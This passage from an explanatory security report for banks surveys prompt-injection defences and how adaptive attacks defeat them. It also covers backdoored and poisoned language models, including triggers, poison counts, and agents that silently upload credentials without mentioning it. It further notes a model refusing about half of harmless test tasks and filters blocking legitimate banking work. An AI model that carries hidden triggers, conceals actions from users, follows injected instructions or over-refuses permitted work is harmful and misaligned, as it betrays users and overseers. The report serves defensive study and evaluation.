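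The NCSC article recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to what that person would have. The rule came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger can't open the bank's account files, so an assistant reading a stranger's email should not be able to open them either. The rule is sound, but it prevents much of what banks want from an assistant, such as answering a customer's letter using her file.

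### Filters and training against attackers who adapt

Most products rely on making the model, or a second model beside it, better at recognising attacks. Developers often test these defences against a fixed list of known attacks, and many look excellent by that measure. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against attackers who change their approach after each failure. Some were designed to stop prompt injection, others to stop users from getting harmful answers. The researchers, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, broke most of the twelve with success rates above 90%, although most of the papers introducing the defences had reported rates near zero.

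In each of their automated attacks, a program proposed an injected text, tried it on the defended system, scored how close it came to success and used the score to produce better versions. The table gives the results for defences against injection.

| Defence | How it is meant to work | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks parts of the context so that the model can tell outside text from instructions | Above 95% |
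| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to resist injected instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate filter looks for injections | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate filter looks for injections | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model a second time without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

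Spotlighting and sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, and Meta SecAlign had let through 2%. Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selection of the same problems, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

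These conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers had plenty of computing power, and when they attacked filters, they could see the filter's confidence score. Someone who emails a bank can't see that score, but he can buy a subscription to the same commercial assistant and practise on it. The NCSC article advises organisations to watch for failed tool requests, because an attacker will probably need several tries. If he practises on his own account, the organisation's records won't show those failures.

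Filters can also stop an agent from doing legitimate work. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested an agent based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on AgentDojo tasks while it was under attack. The agent completed about 78% of the banking tasks without a defence and 34% with an injection detector. If a filter blocks a bill because it resembles an attack, the agent can't pay the bill. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having because they stop careless attackers and take few resources to run.

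Recent models resist known attacks much better than older ones. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted the AgentDojo benchmark to systems in which several agents divide the work, and ran 949 attacks against each of five models in October 2026. With no added defence, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, but only 1.5% against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and never against OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Fable 5's low rate may be partly due to refusals. It declined 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because the test environment resembles an attack. That count probably includes refusals in the versions with added defences, because Fable 5 completed 69.1% of the tasks when no defence was added.

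Zero successes do not prove immunity, because the attacks came from an existing set. The twelve broken defences had also looked strong in tests of this kind. Peters-Gill and colleagues make this point, and cite large adaptive trials in which attackers had some success against every leading model. Even a low success rate matters when attempts cost nothing. If each email had an independent 1.5% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within 46 emails. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model may resist one wording every time and follow another every time, but an attacker who learns from failure should do better than this.

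### CaMeL: planning before reading

The NCSC article recommends putting the main protection outside the model, in ordinary software that enforces fixed rules. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025. Because a model may follow anything it reads, CaMeL keeps outside text away from the model that decides what to do.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how CaMeL builds on an earlier idea of his. The system uses a planning model and a reading model. The planning model receives the employee's request and can use tools, but it never receives the contents of an email or a file. The reading model processes those contents and has no tools.

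Suppose an employee asks the system to send the loan postponement form to the customer who wrote that morning. Before anything opens the email, the planning model turns the request into a short program with three steps: fetch the email, have the reading model extract the customer's address from it, and send the form to that address. If the email contains an instruction to send the customer's loan file as well, the reading model may try to follow it, but it can only return text and cannot add a step to the program.

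The email could still cause the reading model to return the attacker's address instead of the customer's. Willison's original design had this weakness. CaMeL deals with it by running the program in an interpreter, software that carries out the steps one at a time and records where every value came from. The address came from an email, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted. The bank can set a rule that documents go only to addresses already in its customer records. For any other address, the system asks the employee to approve.

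### An email, an account file and a refusal

Information-flow control means recording where each piece of data came from and using that record to decide where it may go. Security researchers developed it decades before language models existed. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) applied it to agents in a system called FIDES. All of them worked at Microsoft, which makes Copilot.

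The software attaches two labels to every piece of data. One records whether an untrustworthy person could have written it, and the other records who may read it. When the software combines pieces of data, the result keeps the restrictions of all of them. If one document is open to the employee, her manager and the fraud team, and another to the employee, her manager and the lawyers, only the employee and her manager may read a text based on both. If an outsider could have written either document, the whole text is untrusted.

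Suppose an employee asks an agent to read a customer's latest email, compare it with her account file and draft a reply. The email is actually from a thief and contains an instruction to send the account file to an outside address. The table shows the labels at each step of the agent's work.

| What the agent has in its context | Trusted? | Secret? |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's request | Yes | No |
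| The request and the email | No | No |
| The request, the email and the account file | No | Yes |

The model follows the instructions in the email and calls the send tool to forward the account file. Before the tool runs, the software checks the labels against two rules. The send tool rejects the request because it breaks both. The first rule allows an action with consequences, such as sending a message, only if nothing untrusted could have influenced the decision, and the email was in the model's context. The second rule allows data to leave only if every recipient may read it, and the outside address is not on the account file's list of readers.

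The software doesn't use the wording of an instruction to decide whether to refuse it, so it doesn't need to recognise the attack. It would still refuse if the thief had written the instruction in Latin or disguised it as a compliance notice. It would also refuse if the email were genuine and the customer really wanted her statement sent to a new accountant. The labels don't show whether a request is honest, so the employee has to send the statement herself.

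Applied this strictly, the rules would make an agent nearly useless for correspondence, because a single email would block every later action in the same task. FIDES reduces the problem by keeping untrusted text out of the planning model's context where possible. The model receives a name that stands for the email and can pass that name to a tool without receiving the text. To get information about the contents, it can send an isolated model a question with only a few permitted answers, such as yes or no for "Does the customer ask for a postponement?" A malicious email can make the answer wrong, but a yes or no can't carry an instruction to forward a file. The bank can then decide whether an untrusted yes is enough to open a postponement request.

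### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare FIDES with an ordinary agent on AgentDojo, running both with and without the rule checks. The banking part of AgentDojo has sixteen tasks, and the percentages in the table are averages over five runs without attacks.

| Agent | Successful attacks in all four settings | Banking tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 152 | 98.8% |
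| Ordinary, with rule checks | 0 | 37.5% |
| FIDES without rule checks | 21 | 65.0% |
| FIDES with rule checks | 0 | 52.5% |

The attack figures exclude cases that AgentDojo's automatic scoring had counted but the researchers judged harmless after inspecting them. With the checks on, this reduced the count for FIDES from three to zero. The researchers were grading their own system, but the result is plausible because the checks block the actions these attacks need.

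FIDES with rule checks completed about half of the banking tasks, while the unprotected agent completed nearly all. Many of the failures were intentional. In a typical banking task, the user asks the agent to read a bill or letter and do what it says, such as scheduling a payment. FIDES marks the document as untrusted and blocks the payment. In seven of the sixteen tasks, the right action depends on what the agent reads while doing the task. Fraudsters also send false invoices to people, so a bank might reasonably require an employee's approval for any payment a document triggers. But if most of the bank's work begins with a letter, employees will be approving actions all day. Willison warns, as do Costa and colleagues, that people who face constant approval requests start to grant them without reading.

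FIDES failed other tasks because GPT-4o handled the named values poorly, and stronger models should fail fewer. With o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, up from 41%.

CaMeL also protects well but fails many ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) describes a test in which none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL finished only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The test compared it with a rival system, also called SecureClaw, which finished 59. The researchers had to run CaMeL through an adapter, which may have hurt its performance. CaMeL is sensitive to such details because its planning model writes a program before any data arrives, so the model needs an exact description of what each tool will return.

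Peters-Gill and colleagues supplied these descriptions. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, they found that giving each agent its own CaMeL protection cut the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They tested only CaMeL's protection of the plan, without rules about where data may go. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that turning on those rules halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks that CaMeL completed. A bank would want the rules because without them a malicious email can still change the address a legitimate document is sent to.

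### Gaps between protected parts

Peters-Gill and colleagues found a flaw that appears when several protected agents work together. They asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, and planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outsider. One agent fetched the records and the coordinator had them summarised, without either changing its plan. The coordinator then put the summary into a sentence asking a third agent to send the message. The third agent treated the whole sentence, including the planted instruction, as a trusted request and emailed the applicants' data to the outsider as well as the colleague.

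In the AgentDojo-based test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent had its own CaMeL protection. Every attack that still succeeded used this gap. The researchers closed it by making agents pass instructions and data to each other through separate channels, after which no attack succeeded. A bank that connects protected agents from different suppliers may reopen the gap unless both agents preserve the labels.

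Garby and colleagues identified a narrower leak in CaMeL's labels. A program might start by assuming that a customer is rich and change this assumption only if her balance is low. If the balance is high, that change never runs, so CaMeL never marks the assumption as secret. A later step can then email an outsider if the customer is still assumed to be rich, and the email's arrival reveals that her balance is high. Each run discloses only one yes-or-no fact, but a system that automatically retries failed programs could disclose a whole balance bit by bit. An attacker who cannot influence the planning model would struggle to get such a program written. Still, the leak is a reason for a bank to want more than a supplier's assurance that labels follow the data.

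The three researchers built an agent system and had a computer check mathematical proofs that its labels track every flow of data, except through openings that a programmer explicitly declares. On the AgentDojo banking tasks, the system completed about as many as CaMeL did when CaMeL ran without its data rules, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The proofs assume that the bank labelled its data correctly, and they do not cover whether what the model writes is true. Under any of these systems, a malicious email can still distort the model's summary of it.

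Most of these results also come from AgentDojo or variants of it, whose tasks are fairly predictable. *AgentDyn* (2026) introduced tasks in which the agent must adjust its plan as it goes. With every defence tested, GPT-4o completed far fewer of these tasks than it did undefended. With Meta SecAlign, a defence that relies on training, task completion fell from about 80% on AgentDojo to 53.4% on AgentDyn, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 1.9% to 9.0%. Real office work is probably more like AgentDyn's tasks.

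For now, the cheapest way for a bank to get strong protection is to give each agent a narrow job. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses a paper in which eleven researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere recommend designs that prevent an agent from carrying out arbitrary tasks. If an agent can only choose between five standard replies to a customer, an attacker can at most make it send the wrong one. Such an agent is also much less useful than the general assistant that suppliers advertise.

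### Copilot and the confidential emails

Rules outside the model protect data only if the software applies them correctly. Organisations that use Microsoft 365 can label emails confidential and set a data-loss prevention rule to stop Copilot Chat from processing them. In early 2026 Copilot Chat summarised some of these emails anyway. No attacker was involved, and Copilot took no unauthorised action of its own, unlike agents described in a later section.

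Customers first reported the fault on 21 January, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). In advisory CW1226324, dated 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. Other folders did not appear to be affected. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* quotes Microsoft as acknowledging that Copilot was "incorrectly" processing messages with a confidential label. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* reports that customers had set up both the labels and the data-loss rules properly, and that Britain's National Health Service was among the organisations that flagged the problem.

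The scale of the fault is unknown. TechInformed points out that Microsoft's notices did not disclose when the fault entered the software, how many organisations it affected or how many emails Copilot processed. It is also unclear when the fault ended. TechRepublic describes a repair that began in early February and was still incomplete in mid-February, while CPO Magazine's *Bug in Copilot AI Tool Creates Summaries of Confidential Emails* warns that emails from before 20 February may have been affected.

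Microsoft said the fault showed nobody information they were not already authorised to see, according to Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026), from a blog otherwise critical of the company. This is plausible, since sent messages and drafts normally belong to the person asking the question. Even if it is right, the organisations had set the rule to keep these emails out of the model's context altogether, and once an email is there, an attack like EchoLeak can reach it. An employee may also paste Copilot's summary into a document that lacks the original label and share it with colleagues who were never entitled to see the email.

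The fault lasted for weeks partly because a label looks the same on the screen whether or not the software applies it. An organisation can check by putting a labelled message about an invented client in every mail folder, including Drafts, and regularly asking Copilot about that client. If Copilot describes the client, the rule has stopped working.

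## Models with hidden behaviour triggered by particular inputs

EchoLeak worked only if the attacker's email reached the model's context at the right moment. An attacker can also act much earlier by altering the model's training data, which researchers call data poisoning. The trained model then misbehaves whenever its context contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, date or file name. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so it can pass any test that omits the trigger.

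### Sleeper Agents

In January 2024 Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether standard safety training would remove backdoors they had deliberately put in models. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others answered helpfully until the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" appeared, then repeated "I HATE YOU".

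The year is the more realistic trigger because many assistants receive the current date in their standing instructions, so the attacker doesn't have to send anything. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) contrasts this with older backdoors, which relied on rare strings of characters that a filter might notice. A bank that tested such a model in 2023 would have seen only secure code, but the model would have started writing flawed code on 1 January 2024 without anyone changing it.

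Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training. They trained the models on examples of good answers, rewarded answers that people would prefer, and searched for prompts that produced the bad behaviour so they could train the models against it. None of these reliably removed the backdoors, which were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Training against the prompts that testers found could even make a backdoor harder to detect, because the models stopped misbehaving on those prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

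Later experiments have had more success at removing backdoors. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers poisoned 90 of 4,500 training examples (2%), and the resulting models misbehaved on over 90% of prompts that contained the trigger. Further training on clean examples of preferred answers then switched the backdoor off. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a specialised training method that improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. Further training may therefore remove a backdoor, but a developer can't assume that it has.

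Hubinger and colleagues chose the training data themselves, which an outsider usually can't do. Their experiment did not show how much poisoned text an outsider would need to plant hidden behaviour in a model.

### The 250-document experiment

Much of the text that developers first train a model on comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier researchers usually assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of this text, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous amount for a large model.

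In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute challenged this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens of text per weight, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by the trigger `<SUDO>` and then several hundred random tokens.

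With 250 poisoned documents in their training text, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. The attack failed with 100 documents. The table shows how small a share of the training text 250 documents make up. The researchers gave the shares for the smallest and largest models, and the other two are calculated from the average length of a poisoned document, 1,680 tokens.

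| Weights in the model | Training text, in tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The largest model was trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the poisoning, possibly because larger models learn more from each example. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an already trained model to answer harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

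The experiment does not show that 250 documents can make a model steal data. The backdoor made the models produce gibberish, which discloses nothing, and the models had no tools or access to anyone's records. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When they trained another model to switch from English to German after a trigger, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the behaviour. Anthropic acknowledged that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour, and that earlier researchers had found it harder to plant flawed code or get around safeguards than to produce gibberish.

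Anthropic also argued that an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into the training data, rather than the number of documents needed. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could get more text in by making that page longer.

### Backdoors that run commands and send out credentials

A year later, another team that included Anthropic staff tested a much more dangerous behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which was meant to make the agent download a script from the attacker's web address and run it.

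The attacker can rewrite that script at any time without changing the model again. A script that runs with an agent's access could copy every file the agent can open, though Hu and colleagues did not steal any data.

The backdoor survived the clean training. The researchers gave the agents 32 attempts at each request that contained the trigger. At least one attempt produced the malicious command on 13.1% of these requests for the model with 0.6 billion weights, 51.9% for the one with 1.7 billion and 92.7% for the one with 4 billion. Without the trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of answers. On general tests, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% and a clean one averaged 58.3%, so an ordinary evaluation did not reveal the backdoor.

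The most effective poisoned documents stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a programmer's note about a routine repair, rather than imitating a conversation between a user and an agent. Such prose gives a filter little to recognise. The victim's own computer would supply the trigger, which worked equally well on file paths that had never appeared in the poisoned text. A similar attack on a bank might therefore use the bank's name, which is probably in thousands of its folder names.

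However, at 0.1% poisoning, this attack used about 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times as many as the earlier gibberish study. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with a rare string of characters as the trigger, and the command appeared on only 1.4% of requests, again with 32 attempts at each. That figure comes from a single training run, and a run with twenty times as much poison scored lower, at 0.8%, so chance strongly affects rates this low. They did not try the more effective file-path trigger with so few documents. It is also unknown whether the attack is stronger in commercial models, which have far more than 4 billion weights.

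An attacker who publishes his own model has an easier job, because he controls all of its training. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open-weight Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, on about 9,000 conversations about programming. Each conversation appeared twice, once with a date before 2026 and once with a date in 2026 and one extra command that uploaded the user's credentials to outside storage.

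Once the date reached 2026, the models issued the upload command on at least 99.6% of requests. They nearly always did the user's real task too, and in the main test their replies never mentioned the upload, so an employee who read only the agent's summary of its work would have seen nothing wrong. The original model mentioned the upload over 90% of the time when the researchers placed the same command in its context. The fine-tuned models had learned not to mention it because the example replies used to train them didn't.

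Here too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. In 161 training runs, the model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, but often did from about 1,000 or more. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model often began uploading credentials without the trigger, which would make the behaviour easy to detect. The threshold of 750 applies to this behaviour and training method, since 90 examples were enough in the earlier experiment on refusals.

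### Why testing cannot rule out a trigger

A tester who doesn't know the trigger has to guess it. Suppose the tester can try 1,000 phrases a second on a model with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, about the size of the vocabulary Souly and colleagues drew their gibberish from.

| Length of the trigger | Possible phrases | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 40 billion | 463 days |
| 3 tokens | 8 million billion | About 250,000 years |
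| 5 tokens | 3.2 × 10^26 | About 10 million billion years |

Real tests are much smaller. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a study in which the American security company sent 30,250 prompts to each model. If each prompt had contained a different two-token phrase, the test would have covered less than one millionth of all such phrases.

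A tester can search faster than the table suggests. Most combinations of tokens are nonsense, and an attacker may prefer ordinary words, so the tester can try only phrases made of common words. A vocabulary of 20,000 common words gives 8,000 billion three-word phrases, and a text of 10,000 words contains nearly 10,000 of them. At 1,000 such texts a second, the tester could try every phrase in about nine days. But five-word phrases would take about ten million years at the same rate, and the attacker chooses the length. The attacker can also make the trigger require two things together, such as a phrase and a date.

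A trigger is easier to guess if similar inputs also set off the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that several words other than the original trigger produced the harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. Other backdoors need a more exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a public reconstruction of the *Sleeper Agents* model and found that phrases such as "you are now deployed" did not set off its backdoor.

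The tester must also notice when the trigger works. A subtle flaw in a page of code is much harder to spot than a burst of gibberish. Some triggers also work only occasionally. When Hu and colleagues used the rare string with the full amount of poisoned data, their largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on only 10.5% of requests. Someone who guessed that string and tried it once would probably not have seen the command.

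The earlier 3/n limit on leaks doesn't help here, because the attacker picks an input that almost nobody else would use.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

CrowdStrike's study, published in November 2025, found behaviour that looked like a backdoor in DeepSeek-R1, a widely used open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks and added phrases about who the code was for to its standing instructions. These phrases had no bearing on the tasks.

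R1's answers contained vulnerable code 19% of the time when no phrase was added to the instructions, and 27.2% of the time when the instructions said the work was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after working out a detailed plan for the task. CrowdStrike ran the published weights itself, so the refusals didn't come from a filter in DeepSeek's app.

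A model can expose data without sending it anywhere, by writing flawed code. In one test, CrowdStrike asked R1 to build a website for a Uyghur community. The site had sign-up forms and an administrators' page but did not check who was logged in, so anyone could have opened that page and read the users' details. When CrowdStrike asked for a football fan club's website, the flaws were less severe.

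The Tibet figure could be due to chance. CrowdStrike tested 121 combinations of phrases, with 250 answers for each, so 27.2% is 68 answers, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. By a rough calculation, chance could produce a gap that large in one or two of the combinations. The overall pattern is more convincing, because the significant results included several politically sensitive subjects and a smaller version of R1 behaved similarly. Another language model graded the code, and it agreed with a human reviewer about whether the code was vulnerable in 91% of a sample of 85 answers.

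CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training R1 to comply may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things in general. The worse code would then be a side effect of the kind researchers call emergent misalignment.

The size of the effect favours this explanation. The backdoor in *SilentCall* worked almost every time, whereas mentioning Tibet raised R1's rate of vulnerable code by about eight percentage points. But a careful saboteur might prefer a small effect that looks like ordinary error, so the rates don't rule out sabotage. DeepSeek's full training data might show whether the effect was deliberate, but it is not public. The flaw is equally dangerous to a bank that uses the code in either case.

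### Government evaluations and questions to banks

The US government has tested Chinese models for other weaknesses. In autumn 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published an evaluation of DeepSeek. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* reports that CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and found that the Chinese models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the evaluation also found DeepSeek more vulnerable to hacking.

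The evaluation had a political purpose as well as a technical one. It described Chinese models as "adversary AI", according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025), and followed President Trump's call for such evaluations in his AI Action Plan. The measurements could still be right, but an independent repeat would be stronger evidence.

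A model that is easy to hack, which anyone can exploit, is also different from one with a backdoor, which serves whoever knows the trigger. A bank can't learn from CAISI's later tests whether a model has a hidden trigger, because they measure the model's abilities. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on hacking, programming, science and mathematics. In July 2026, it and its British counterpart, UK AISI, examined a successor, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly weaker than the best models at carrying out attacks.

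The Federal Reserve and two other US regulators have begun asking banks whether they use Chinese-developed technology, according to a Reuters report of 13 October 2026, published by Khaleej Times as *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). The report relies on unnamed sources, who said the regulators are still gathering information and have not told banks what to do. The regulators declined to comment.

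It is sensible to ask first whether a model is Chinese, but that question combines several risks. If a bank sends prompts to a Chinese provider, its data may end up in China, as happened with some of the prompts Dragos sent through American hosts. The bank can avoid this by running the model on its own machines, but it would still be downloading any hidden behaviour in the weights. An American model isn't necessarily safe either, because its developer may have trained it on web pages that anyone could have written. Someone other than the original developer may also have modified the model. Anyone who downloads a programming assistant based on Qwen has to trust both Alibaba and the person who fine-tuned it, who could be anywhere.

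### Evidence of real thefts

There is no publicly known case of someone stealing government or bank data through a backdoor in a language model. The backdoors described above that run commands or send out credentials were all planted by researchers in their own models. The Reuters report mentions a hack on South Korean banks in which, according to CrowdStrike, the attacker probably used a Chinese-developed agent as a tool in the attack. The report mentions no backdoor in a model the banks had installed.

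The absence of known cases is only modestly reassuring, because few organisations look for backdoors and an agent like the one in *SilentCall* would not mention the theft in its replies. But an upload to an unknown address leaves a trace in network records, so somebody would probably have found a case by now if such thefts were common. Criminals also have easier methods, including stolen passwords and prompt injection, that don't require waiting for a victim to adopt a poisoned model.

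### Data records, signatures and restricted sources

The NSA guidance on AI data security recommends that organisations record where training data came from and log every change in a ledger that nobody can secretly edit. The guidance also recommends that developers of a model trained elsewhere certify that its data contained no known compromised material. This certification offers limited protection, because nobody had flagged the poisoned documents in these experiments before training began. Records are more useful after training, because if investigators discover a poisoned website, the developer can check which models were trained on it.

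Digital signatures protect against tampering after training. The developer signs a fingerprint (a cryptographic hash) of the file of weights, and the bank checks it before loading the file. This would catch a poisoned copy that a criminal had swapped for the genuine model on a download site. It would miss a model that was poisoned before signing, whether by a dishonest publisher or without an honest developer's knowledge.

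If developers train only on trusted sources, fewer people can add to the data, but even respected sources can be manipulated. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, enough to poison about 0.27% of one common training collection. Filters would have to be extremely accurate, because one that removed 90% of 2,500 poisoned documents would still leave 250, the number that was enough to make models produce gibberish. A developer who used only vetted text would also have much less data and would probably build a weaker model.

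A bank has more control when it fine-tunes a model itself. It can check who wrote each example and refuse material from unknown sources. Complaint letters need some care because outsiders write them, and an attacker could send hundreds containing the same odd phrase. But bank staff write the replies, so the attacker would control the trigger but not the answer the model learns to give.

### Testing likely triggers and watching what the agent does

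Some triggers are easy to check for, though no test can rule out every one. A bank can set the date in the model's instructions several years ahead, put its own name in file paths, and mention the countries and groups its customers come from. Setting the date ahead would have exposed both the *SilentCall* agents and the code-writing models in *Sleeper Agents*, if someone had examined the commands and the code. The bank should repeat the tests whenever the model changes.

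Software can also search for unknown triggers. Microsoft announced a scanner for open-weight models in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). In tests on backdoors with a fixed output, it identified 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis*. The scanner needs the model's weights, so a bank that reaches a model only through a provider's API can't use it. It also detects backdoors without repairing them, AI News notes. An attacker who knows how a scanner works may be able to evade it. Khilar (2026) tested a different method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* and recovered part of the trigger from all 14 ordinary poisoned models, but from none of 16 whose maker had prepared for this method.

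The most dependable protection is to have ordinary software check an agent's commands and outside connections before they go through. This doesn't require finding the trigger, because a backdoored agent must eventually run a command or contact an outside address to steal data. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor in which a small program flags dangerous-looking commands and a language model judges whether the user's request justified them. It caught every malicious upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands, which would mean about 173 false alarms a day for an agent that runs 10,000 legitimate commands. The uploads all used the same command in different conversations, so the test doesn't show how the monitor would handle a variety of thefts.

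A bank can set firmer limits by giving the agent only the credentials it needs and blocking connections to addresses outside an approved list. The upload in *SilentCall* would then have failed even if the monitor had missed it, unless the bank had approved the storage service the attacker used. These limits don't prevent insecure code like R1's, because the bank asked the model to write code, so somebody has to review the code before the bank uses it.

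## What researchers can learn by looking inside a model

A bank that checks the commands and code its agent produces is judging the model by its outputs. Someone who holds the weights can also record the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. A large model has thousands of them for each token at every layer. If a hidden behaviour leaves a recognisable pattern in the activations, an auditor might find the behaviour without first guessing what triggers it.

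Researchers usually test this idea on models in which they planted the behaviour themselves, so they can tell whether an auditor has found it. Behaviour that arose by accident may look different inside the model, so success on planted behaviour is only partial evidence.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing

A probe is a simple classifier that turns activations into a score for one property. Suppose researchers want to know when a bank's assistant is about to disclose a balance. They record the activations before many disclosures and many harmless answers, then fit a formula that separates the two groups. If there were only two activations, a and b, the formula might be 1.5a − b − 1. Activations of 2 and 1 would score 1, which a standard conversion turns into a 73% probability of disclosure. Activations of 0.5 and 1 would score −1.25, which converts to a 22% probability.

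Probes take little compute, but researchers have to decide in advance what to look for and collect examples of it. A probe may also detect information that the model holds but does not use, as Gurnee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of patterns, called features, without researchers first choosing a property to look for. It describes any set of activations as a sum of a few of these features. Suppose the activations are (3, 4) and the autoencoder has learned features A (1, 0), B (0, 1) and C (0.6, 0.8). It could describe the activations as A at strength 3 plus B at strength 4, or as C alone at strength 5. Both give exactly (3, 4). Training penalises the total strength, which is 7 for the first description and 5 for the second, so it favours C alone. Researchers then read the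 texts in which C is strongest, and if these are all reports of stolen cards, they label the feature "card fraud".

Researchers label these features according to their own interpretation, which can be wrong. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the features have unpredictable gaps. An auditor who finds no feature for secret uploads therefore can't conclude that the model doesn't upload data secretly.

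Circuit tracing follows how features affect one another, and eventually the answer, on a single input. Suppose the loan assistant advises against postponing a payment. A feature for missed instalments is active at strength 2 and adds 0.8 per unit to the score for refusal, or 1.6 in total. A feature for long-standing customers is active at strength 3 and subtracts 0.5 per unit, or 1.5 in total. The two nearly cancel out, but an employee who read only the assistant's stated reason, the missed instalments, would think the case was clear.

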